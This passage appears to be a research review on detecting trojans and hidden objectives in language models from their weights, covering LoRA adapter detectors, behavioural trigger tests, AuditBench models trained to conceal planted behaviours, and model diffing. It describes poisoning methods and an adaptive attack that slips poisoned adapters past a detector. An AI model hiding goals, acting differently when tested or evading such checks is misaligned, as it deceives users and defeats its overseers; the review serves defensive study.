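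The small number of reference models would have been an obstacle in any case. Suppose a defender has six clean and six trojaned models and looks for single weights that separate the two groups. There are 924 possible sets of six models that could have the highest values of a weight, and two of them, the six trojaned models and the six clean ones, separate the groups perfectly. For a weight unrelated to the trojan, the chance of a perfect separation is therefore about 0.2%, so among 7 billion weights, about 15 million would separate the groups by coincidence. A classifier could not distinguish these weights from the ones the trojan changed.

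With 20 clean and 20 trojaned models, the expected number of weights that perfectly separate the two groups by chance falls to about 0.1, though many would still come close. A well-funded defender could afford to fine-tune 40 models of this size. In Huster and colleagues' experiments on much smaller networks, their linear classifier generally needed about 50 models. Adding more reference models also doesn't solve the problem of spare capacity.

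Most language models are built from shared public models, which helps the defender. In the threat TrojAI considered, an attacker downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it under a similar name. The defender can often get the same public model and subtract its weights from the suspect model's, as the linear classifier does. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI trained its smaller networks from scratch when it could, partly to keep this subtraction from making detection too easy.

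Subtraction may help most against direct weight edits. BadEdit, the attack that needs only 15 clean samples, changes selected feed-forward blocks inside the model. If the attacker does nothing else, the difference from the public model is zero everywhere except in those blocks, so the edit would be very easy to spot. Full fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, whether or not the training data are poisoned, so the defender has to distinguish the small changes made by poisoned training from those made by clean training. An attacker can also hide an edit by fine-tuning the model on clean data afterwards. BadEdit uses rare tokens as triggers partly so that such training would not overwrite the trojan.

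## Can poisoned LoRA adapters be recognised from their weights?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a public language model by freezing its weights and training a small update alongside them. A LoRA adapter file holds only this update, so a defender doesn't need to subtract the base model first. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 10,000 adapters shared on the model repository Hugging Face by January 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* puts the number on public hubs at hundreds of thousands in 2026.

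An attacker can train a poisoned adapter on a consumer graphics card and upload it as a useful tool. Users can verify the base model by its checksum, so the adapter is the only file they have to judge.

### What an adapter contains

If W₀ is the frozen weight matrix of a layer, the adapter adds a second matrix BA, and the layer computes

y = W₀x + BAx

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is called the rank. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full update would have 1,000,000 numbers. At rank 16, B has 1,000 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 1,000, for a total of 32,000.

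Using fewer parameters limits the updates LoRA can represent. At rank 1, for example, multiplying the column (2, 1, 0) by the row (1, 3, 2) gives the rows (2, 6, 4), (1, 3, 2) and (0, 0, 0), which are all multiples of (1, 3, 2). At rank 16, every row of the update is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows, so the update has at most 16 non-zero singular values.

LoRA adapters suit weight analysis because a detector has fewer numbers to process than with a full network and, as with any set of networks fine-tuned from one model, permutation symmetry is not a problem. Doubling B and halving A changes both factors but leaves their product BA the same, so the detectors below work mainly from the product.

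### A classifier for whole adapters

Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters, about 70% of them for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The triggers included rare words, fixed sentences, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. Some trojans forced a classification, and others made the model produce toxic text.

The collection is made up of many smaller sets, each usually containing 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters for one base model and one attack. Sun and colleagues trained a separate detector on 400 adapters from each set, including 40 for validation, and tested it on the other 100.

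PEFTGuard, the detector built by Sun and colleagues, takes as input the adapter's updates to the query and value matrices, two of the four weight matrices in an attention layer. For Llama 2, it stacks 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, which hold just over a billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer compresses the stack, and fully connected layers classify the result. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with average pooling, accuracy fell to 50%.

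PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every attack and all seven language models. It reached 97% with only 100 training adapters. Sun and colleagues adapted MNTD to use the last hidden layer's activations. This version reached 88% on sentiment classifiers but 51% on adapters for following instructions, where PEFTGuard scored 100%.

The next table covers attacks the detector was not trained on. The adapters sort news articles by topic. The middle column is for the most accurate detector trained on a single other attack.

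| Unseen attack | Trained on one other attack: accuracy / AUC | Trained on the three others: accuracy / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 61% / 0.845 | 93% / 0.922 |
| Rare word | 57% / 0.828 | 90% / 0.946 |
| Sentence structure | 54% / 0.892 | 91% / 0.993 |
| Biblical style | 95% / 0.986 | 95% / 0.989 |

Three of the four detectors trained on a single attack ranked adapters fairly well, but their thresholds were useless for separating poisoned adapters from clean ones. Training on three attacks helped only when Sun and colleagues added contrastive learning, which trains the classifier to represent adapters with the same label similarly, and averaged the parameters of three classifiers trained this way. Without the averaging, the detector for unseen sentence structures had an AUC of 0.972 but an accuracy of 68%.

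These tests are easier than they seem because all four attacks shared one set of 250 clean adapters, so only the poisoned half came from a new attack. The same was true of Huster and colleagues' trigger swap on Fashion-MNIST.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and adjusts a poisoned adapter's weights until the copy accepts it. They conclude that evasion considerably reduces the attacker's performance, but in one setting every adjusted adapter passed PEFTGuard and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 96.9%. The trojans' average success rate fell from 99.9% to 45.5%, with a spread of ±48 points. That spread is nearly the largest possible for that average, so most trojans must have worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. An attacker can test the adapters and publish one that still works.

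### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use far fewer numbers. They take the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices of the 21st layer and compute five features for each:

- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values;
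- the entropy of these shares;
- the kurtosis of the update's entries.

The third and fourth features measure how concentrated the update is. If an update has singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1, the largest has a 0.6 share of their sum, and the entropy of the shares is 1.09. Four equal values would give a share of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a trojan to concentrate the update because it is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. To save computation, they calculate the singular values from a 16 × 16 matrix that has the same non-zero singular values as the full update.

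A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score. The threshold lies a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score on a validation set. If these scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. When the two groups overlap, the threshold is set to maximise the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each base model, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and 50 of each for testing. The clean calibration adapters came from eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics, code and film reviews. Half the poisoned ones had the rare token "cf" as their trigger and half had the phrase "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples poisoned. The detector made no mistakes on any of the three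 models.

The stated limits are the need for labelled adapters from every new model family, the compute needed for the features, and the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know could try to evade it by spreading the update over more directions. Stronger shifts between calibration and test adapters are left for future work.

That last limit matters a lot, because the test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The adapters also appear to change only the layer that the detector examines, while most adapters in use change many layers. With 50 clean test adapters per model, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

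### One statistic from 196 matrices

The weight detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses simpler features. The paper's adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as injections (attempts to smuggle in instructions). The poisoned examples are injections that begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and are labelled "benign".

Each adapter updates seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in all. For each update, the detector computes the norm

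‖BA‖ / √(inputs × outputs)

and a few other quantities, such as the entropy of the singular values. Averages, maxima and similar summaries across the 196 matrices reduce these to 19 features per adapter.

The standard deviation of the 196 norms separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all 4 clean ones. It ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is about 1%, and the threshold comes from the same 34 adapters.

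An unrelated feature would rank the four clean adapters lowest about once in 46,376 tries, so this result is unlikely to be luck, even though the feature was the best of 19. It is less clear what the feature measures.

### The trojan or the training?

A fair comparison needs clean and poisoned adapters that differ only in the poison. The Qwen adapters come closest, as all had rank 16 and were trained for 200 steps on the same 546 clean examples, with 15 to 24 extra examples for the poisoned ones. Training length could have helped MNTD, but it can't explain this result.

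However, the statistic can also be high for adapters whose trojans don't work. Three adapters were trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and their triggers worked on at most 1.7% of injections, the same as for a clean adapter. Their norms still had standard deviations of 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, above the highest clean value of 1.052. The value of 1.113 is higher than the average for adapters with 20 poisoned examples, whose triggers worked on most injections.

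PEFTGuard's collection shows the same pattern. Its adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training, had an average attack success rate of 11%, yet a detector trained on such adapters classified them perfectly. Sun and colleagues included weak trojans on purpose, because even occasional toxic output is a risk.

The detectors are therefore probably recognising the effects of poisoned data, whether or not the model learned the trojan. That may help a defender, since a failed attack is also a reason to avoid an uploader. But harmless data could have similar effects. In the Qwen experiment, the poisoned examples contradict the other labels, as a careless developer's mislabelled examples would. Useful controls would be to add the same examples with the trigger phrase and correct labels, or with wrong labels and no phrase, but the paper reports neither.

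Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give some evidence that the update itself contains the trojan. For the Llama adapters, they listed the 20 tokens most favoured by the strongest direction of the update to the output matrix. With 5% poisoning, a variant of "HACK", a token from the attacker's intended output, ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning it was usually missing from the list, though the detector still worked. They don't state which data or how many training steps they used for the poisoned adapters, so training differences other than the poisoning could account for part of the perfect score.

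The most useful features also differed between the two 2026 papers. Norms were the best features for the Qwen filter, while several measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, norms were among the weakest features, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, while the largest singular value's share reached 0.75 to 0.83. This is probably because the clean adapters varied more in one study than in the other. The clean Qwen filters differed only in their random seed, so a 1% change in norm stood out. Adapters trained on eight different datasets probably have very different norms, which would hide such a change. Adapters in a public repository vary even more.

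The two detectors that read only attention updates might also miss a trojan in the feed-forward blocks, which their own test adapters mostly or entirely left unchanged. In the paper's experiment on one poisoned Qwen adapter, replacing the outputs of the feed-forward output matrices in layers 18 to 21 with those of a clean adapter cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%.

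### Other base models, ranks and merged adapters

The norm statistics don't carry over well from one kind of adapter to another. The table gives AUCs from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* for the standard deviation and average of the norms.

| Base model | Rank | Clean / poisoned adapters | Standard deviation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 3 / 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
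| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 4 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3 / 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

Despite the perfect scores at ranks 8 and 32, the rank-16 threshold flags none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, because rank changes the norms far more than poisoning does. A defender can read the rank in the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it. The number of training steps and the learning rate probably affect the norms too, but an uploader need not disclose them.

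On Qwen 7B, none of the 19 features had an AUC above 0.70, although the trojans were stronger. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% on the 1.5B model. On the 1.5B model, poisoning shifted the standard deviation of the norms by about four times its natural variation among clean adapters. On the 7B model, the shift was a quarter of the natural variation, and the random seed affected the standard deviation more than poisoning did. This fits the argument that trojans are harder to detect in larger networks. The comparison is cleaner than most because the task, data, rank and training steps stayed the same, but it covers only one 7B model.

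PEFTGuard detected trojans almost perfectly on models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The failure on Qwen 7B may therefore be due to the use of simple norm statistics, though Sun and colleagues also trained PEFTGuard on hundreds of adapters and mostly poisoned larger tasks.

The Llama result in the last row is weak evidence. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, an unrelated feature has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, so about two of 19 such features would do so by luck. The statistic that worked on Qwen failed on Llama, and a defender would not have known in advance which one to use instead.

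PEFTGuard handled changes of rank better. A detector trained at rank 256 was 96% to 100% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also transferred to several LoRA variants, but on AdaLoRA adapters its AUC was 0.000. Every clean adapter scored higher than every poisoned one, so the detector had learned a real difference, but one that was reversed under a different training method. PEFTGuard also can't process adapters for a base model whose matrices differ in size from those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues shrank all inputs to a common size, which worked on known models, but they leave open whether it works on new ones.

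Merging adds the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, so the adapter is no longer a separate file. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* treats the update as lost after merging. A defender who has the exact base model could recover it by subtraction, apart from rounding errors. If several adapters were merged, subtraction gives only the sum of their updates, in which clean updates may mask a poisoned one. Sun and colleagues cite work in which attackers combined poisoned adapters with clean ones and the trojan survived. None of the three papers reports detection scores for such mixtures.

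### Running the adapter instead

A behavioural test also works on merged models. The test in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* puts 21 candidate phrases in front of known injections and records how often the filter labels those injections benign. It uses the average rate over all phrases and the gap between that average and the rate for the most effective phrase.

On the 34 Qwen 1.5B adapters, both statistics separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, even when the phrases did not include the exact trigger. The trojan had generalised to other RFC numbers, so any similar citation activated it. When no phrase mentioned an RFC, the AUCs fell to 0.91 and 0.93, and the test missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters. The weight statistic detected all of the adapters that the test missed.

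The behavioural thresholds carried over better than the weight thresholds. Without adjustment, they flagged all nine poisoned adapters tested on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B and passed the one clean adapter for each model.

However, the test depends on guessing something close to the trigger. For a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the gap failed when none of the phrases were similar. It was between 0.019 and 0.031 for the poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, which would have raised a false alarm at the threshold of 0.025. The defender also has to know which wrong answer an attacker would want. That is obvious for a filter with two labels, but not for an adapter that writes free text.

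## Could a weight classifier find hidden objectives in a frontier model?

A poisoned adapter has an attacker, poisoned training examples and a trigger. A hidden objective, which is a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose, may have none of these. For example, a chatbot might steer its conversations so that users become emotionally attached to it. If it does this with everyone, there is no trigger to search for. There is also no attacker or poisoned data if it learned the habit by accident, for instance because training rewarded answers that kept people talking. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes research on a related effect, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour outside that task.

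There is also no agreed way to label a model as having a hidden objective. The TrojAI test team knew which networks contained trojans because it had put them there. Nobody has a comparable record of the goals that came out of ordinary training, and people can disagree about what counts as a hidden goal. A chatbot that praises its maker's products might be pursuing a hidden goal, doing what its maker wanted, or repeating a pattern from its training data.

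A weight classifier would still be attractive. A model that conceals a goal might behave well whenever someone tests it, but its weights are the same during the test and afterwards. The argument that such a classifier could work on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, has three premises:

1. Objectives leave regular traces in the weights.
2. Researchers can build reference models with known hidden objectives, and clean ones to compare them with.
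3. The traces in the reference models also appear in the frontier model.

If all three hold, the usual procedure for trojans should work for objectives too.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

The best evidence for such traces comes from fine-tuned language models whose original version is public. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and compute the singular vectors of the difference. They keep the top 20 vectors from each of two matrices per layer, assuming that these correspond to newly learned behaviour. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest similarity between each vector and the model's activations. They flag any input whose similarity to a vector falls outside that vector's recorded range.

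An ordinary input raises a false alarm only if it sets a new record in some direction. With t directions and n inputs, the chance that the latest input sets a record is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the chance is at most about 0.26%.

They tested the method on language models that drop their safety restrictions when a trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered completions, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations.

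Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of public models is closer to a search for hidden objectives, because nobody told them what to look for. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations at each extreme. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts that could suit an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers believe nobody had documented this before.

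The audit has gaps, however. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo training examples the researchers sampled were political, but none of OLMo's directions were political. They suggest the data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but the method could also have missed a change. The method finds only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, and it needs the base model to work reliably. When the researchers used the fine-tuned weights alone, trojan detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

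Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own weight changes. They fine-tuned 4,760 rank-1 LoRA adapters, each of which makes the model bring up one topic, such as the NBA, when a secret code appears at the start of the user's message. They then trained a single extra adapter A on 4,660 of these, to minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ L(Mᵢ with A, q, yᵢ)

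Here Mᵢ is the model with the i-th weight change, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", yᵢ is the correct topic and L is the cross-entropy of the answer. Applying A to a model with an unfamiliar weight change should make that model name its own hidden topic.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by their similarity to the truth. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 100 held-out weight changes of each kind. Goel and colleagues made the second kind by fine-tuning on news stories that share one headline, and the model then had to recover that headline.

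| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Extra adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Extra adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is very good at the kind of change it was trained on and nearly useless on the other. The first one also handles new triggers. It still scored 4.66 when Goel and colleagues replaced the code with an invisible character. But it can't identify the trigger. When they retrained it to report the three-digit code, it got none of 100 right on any of five models.

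For a hidden objective, failing on a new kind of behaviour is a bigger problem than failing to find the trigger, because an auditor doesn't know what kind of objective to expect and the objective may not have a trigger. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets could help. They leave open whether their adapter uses the weights at all, since it runs together with the fine-tuned model and could be using the model's activations instead.

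### A classifier for training objectives

The experiment closest to the proposed classifier is in Paul (2026), *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers, but with the preferences reversed. Eight of these learned to prefer harmful answers, and six learned to prefer unhelpful ones. The features were singular-value statistics like those used by the LoRA trojan detectors, plus the directions of the strongest singular vectors.

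A logistic regression told the two objectives apart with an AUC of 1.00, but the test had only five adapters. If they split three to two, an unrelated score would separate them perfectly one time in ten. A second analysis is more convincing. Without using labels, Paul computed the direction in which the DPO adapters' weight changes varied most. The adapters' positions along this direction also separated the two objectives perfectly, and were unrelated to the number of training steps.

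But Paul used one random seed and 200 training examples for each objective, so the adapters within a group differ mainly in how long they trained. The separation may come from differences between the two sets of examples rather than between the objectives. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and different examples for each objective would show which is responsible.

Paul also separated the altered adapters from ten healthy ones with an AUC of 1.00. But the healthy ones came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a classifier could have succeeded by recognising the training method. Another test makes that more likely. It used adapters from a third method, which writes a behavioural direction straight into the weights without training. The classifier trained on DPO adapters scored all of these as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. PEFTGuard's scores reversed in the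 same way on AdaLoRA adapters. The comparison is imperfect, because the adapters from the third method could no longer write coherent text.

The geometry was somewhat related to behaviour. Adapters that preferred harmful answers complied with 26.6% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the compliance rate was 0.72.

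None of Paul's adapters had a hidden objective. They support the idea that training leaves traces of its goal in the weights, and so does *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026), which predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights alone. A separate question is whether a concealed goal leaves different traces from an openly pursued one. Training a model to deny a goal in conversation doesn't obviously remove the goal's traces from the weights, so concealment may be less of a problem for weight analysis than for interviewing the model.

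### Reading the numbers directly

A capable language model might not need reference models. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. It could not run code. Each model had 190 million weights, and the poisoned one wrote gibberish after a certain keyword.

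| Pair that Astra had to judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model and one poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless adapter and one that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and one with a trojan | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Guessing would give seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time, so only the first and third rows suggest a real ability. In the first row, Astra noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model and untouched ones in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. A hidden objective that makes a model write ordinary sentences would not produce this difference in embeddings.

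The lying and scamming adapters resemble a hidden objective more closely, because they act without a trigger. Goworek and colleagues made only four adapters for this test, two harmless and two malicious, so there were at most four different pairs and the 32 answers weren't independent. Astra never worked out what the malicious adapters did. An auditor of a frontier model doesn't start with two models, one of which is known to be malicious.

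They gave Astra a purer test of reading a goal, using small networks that they had trained to play games of their own design. The networks have about 17,000 weights and learned their goal from the start of training. In one game, the player is an asteroid that has to hit a spaceship patrolling the bottom row while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described a player that descends past moving hazards to a moving target at the bottom. It didn't notice that the ship fires the hazards, and it named the game Frogger all three times. Goworek and colleagues showed that a simple heatmap of the first layer reveals most of the layout, because each input in these networks represents a known square of the board, whereas a language model's first layer has no such map.

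Kabra and colleagues train their weight-reading model on harmless defects instead of labelled trojans. This approach could suit hidden objectives, for which true examples are missing, but the networks they studied have only about 2,000 weights.

### Test models that keep a secret

Researchers can build models with known hidden objectives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 from Llama 3.3 70B. They used 14 behaviours, including secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, trying to make users emotionally dependent, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing a model that behaves like this. A second round of training, also in two versions, then taught the models not to admit the behaviour, for a total of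 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

To compare auditing tools, the team had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, interview each test model and make ten guesses about its secret. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
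| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. Two of them, text completion and writing the user's next message, take the model out of the assistant role in which it learned to keep quiet. The third, forcing the start of the answer, leaves it in that role but can draw out replies that it would otherwise avoid. The five white-box tools changed the model's activations or translated them into something readable, and none of them analyzed the weights. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger version of that training,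 they did three to four percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

White-box tools could still help a lot with a particular secret. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that this tool also beat all the other interpretability methods it was compared with on models trained to keep a secret word.

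AuditBench built on an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models, the programs that score answers during training, prefer. One was that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. Goel and colleagues note that the rules denied the teams access to the original model. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the trained model with the original to find tokens the trained model rates higher. On ordinary text, the top tokens were variants of "AI", and on Spanish or multilingual text, words for colours appeared. This method compares outputs, so it doesn't use the weights directly either.

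Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, have detected when "sleeper agent" test models were about to act on a planted trojan. But a probe classifies a model's state on one input, not the model as a whole.

AuditBench isn't enough to train a weight classifier, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. Anyone building a classifier would have to add clean models that went through the same two rounds of training with harmless content. Otherwise the classifier could learn to detect the second round of training instead of the hidden behaviour. The fairest test would be to train the classifier on 13 of the 14 behaviours and check it on the last, because an auditor can't expect to have seen a model's hidden behaviour before.

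Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that emerges on its own might be spread more widely. The average success rate of audits also ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

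### Why a frontier model is a different problem

Developers train very few frontier models, and those models differ in size, architecture and training. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier generally needed about 50 networks of a single architecture, and nobody can afford to train 50 frontier models from scratch for a detector. Fine-tuned copies of one model are much cheaper. In AuditBench, planting a behaviour with 6,000 conversations in batches of eight takes 750 training steps. The affordable reference models are therefore ones given a specific behaviour late in training, while a frontier model's hidden objective may have formed gradually over the whole of training.

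A frontier model also has no clean version to compare it with. A defender who downloads a suspicious Llama adapter can compare the adapted model with the original Llama. But if a goal arose during pretraining, every later version of the model has it, including any copy the developer might label clean. Even AuditBench didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an investigator may report a real quirk and be marked wrong.

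*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) replaces the clean twin with a panel of other models and looks for features in the audited model that the panel's features can't account for. This method found three planted objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the corresponding features removed the behaviour and left the control answers unaffected. The method compares activations. It would miss a goal shared by the whole panel, which is possible if developers train on similar data in similar ways.

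The false-alarm rate is even harder to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, a developer would need to run the classifier on about 60 clean frontier models without a single false alarm. There are not that many frontier models of one kind, and nobody could certify that they are clean. A score from such a classifier could at most be a reason to examine a model more closely.

Several other obstacles to detecting trojans also apply to hidden objectives. A larger network may have more spare capacity where a change could go unnoticed, TrojAI's work on large language models produced no scores for weight analysis, and the proofs that some trojans are undetectable rule out any guarantee of detection. Accidental objectives give the defender one advantage, because nobody designed them to evade a detector. The defender loses that advantage if the developer trains the model until the detector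 no longer flags it.

There are other reasons for some optimism. An objective that influences every conversation should affect more of the network than a trojan triggered by one phrase. Astra's better results on the lying and scamming adapters than on the trojaned ones fit this, though four adapters are weak evidence. Frontier models may also be more alike than their names suggest. Goworek and colleagues sent twelve short texts to several models and found identical token counts across GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and also across Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. They note that a shared tokeniser doesn't prove a shared base model. But if successive releases are the same model with further training, their developer can subtract the weights of one from those of the next.

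### Comparing checkpoints of one model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. When a model has no clean twin, they can compare it with an earlier checkpoint instead. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists tracking how concepts develop during pretraining as one use. Comparing pretraining checkpoints matters for objectives that don't come from late fine-tuning.

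Most of this work compares activations or outputs. The crosscoder, a common tool, learns a shared dictionary of features from the activations of both models. It treats a feature as exclusive to one model if the feature's strength, measured by a norm, is large in that model and small in the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that some of these differences can come from how the dictionary is trained rather than from the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the tool to models with different architectures and presents it as a first step that needs rigorous validation.

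*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for comparing models, one of them based on sparse autoencoders. Both found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model, and both detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice. But they missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Instead, they found that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning. Subtle goals are likely to be missed in this way because ordinary training changes many things at once.

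White-box work at Anthropic, a frontier developer, also focuses on a model's internal representations. Several Anthropic researchers helped build AuditBench, which includes activation tools, and the company's J-Lens puts internal representations into words. Goworek and colleagues say that J-Lens produces more text about a model than the model itself writes, and suggest that AI agents could read that text.

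A developer could fine-tune perhaps 50 copies of an earlier checkpoint with planted objectives and 50 with harmless ones, train a classifier on the weight changes, and apply it to the difference between two real checkpoints. All the models would share an architecture and an order of neurons, which removes two of the worst problems for weight analysis. But the real difference would reflect weeks of training on many tasks, while each reference difference would reflect a little fine-tuning on one objective. Goel and colleagues' adapter failed on a much smaller shift, from hidden topics to news headlines. And if the earlier checkpoint already had the hidden objective, subtracting its weights would remove the trace the classifier needs to detect.
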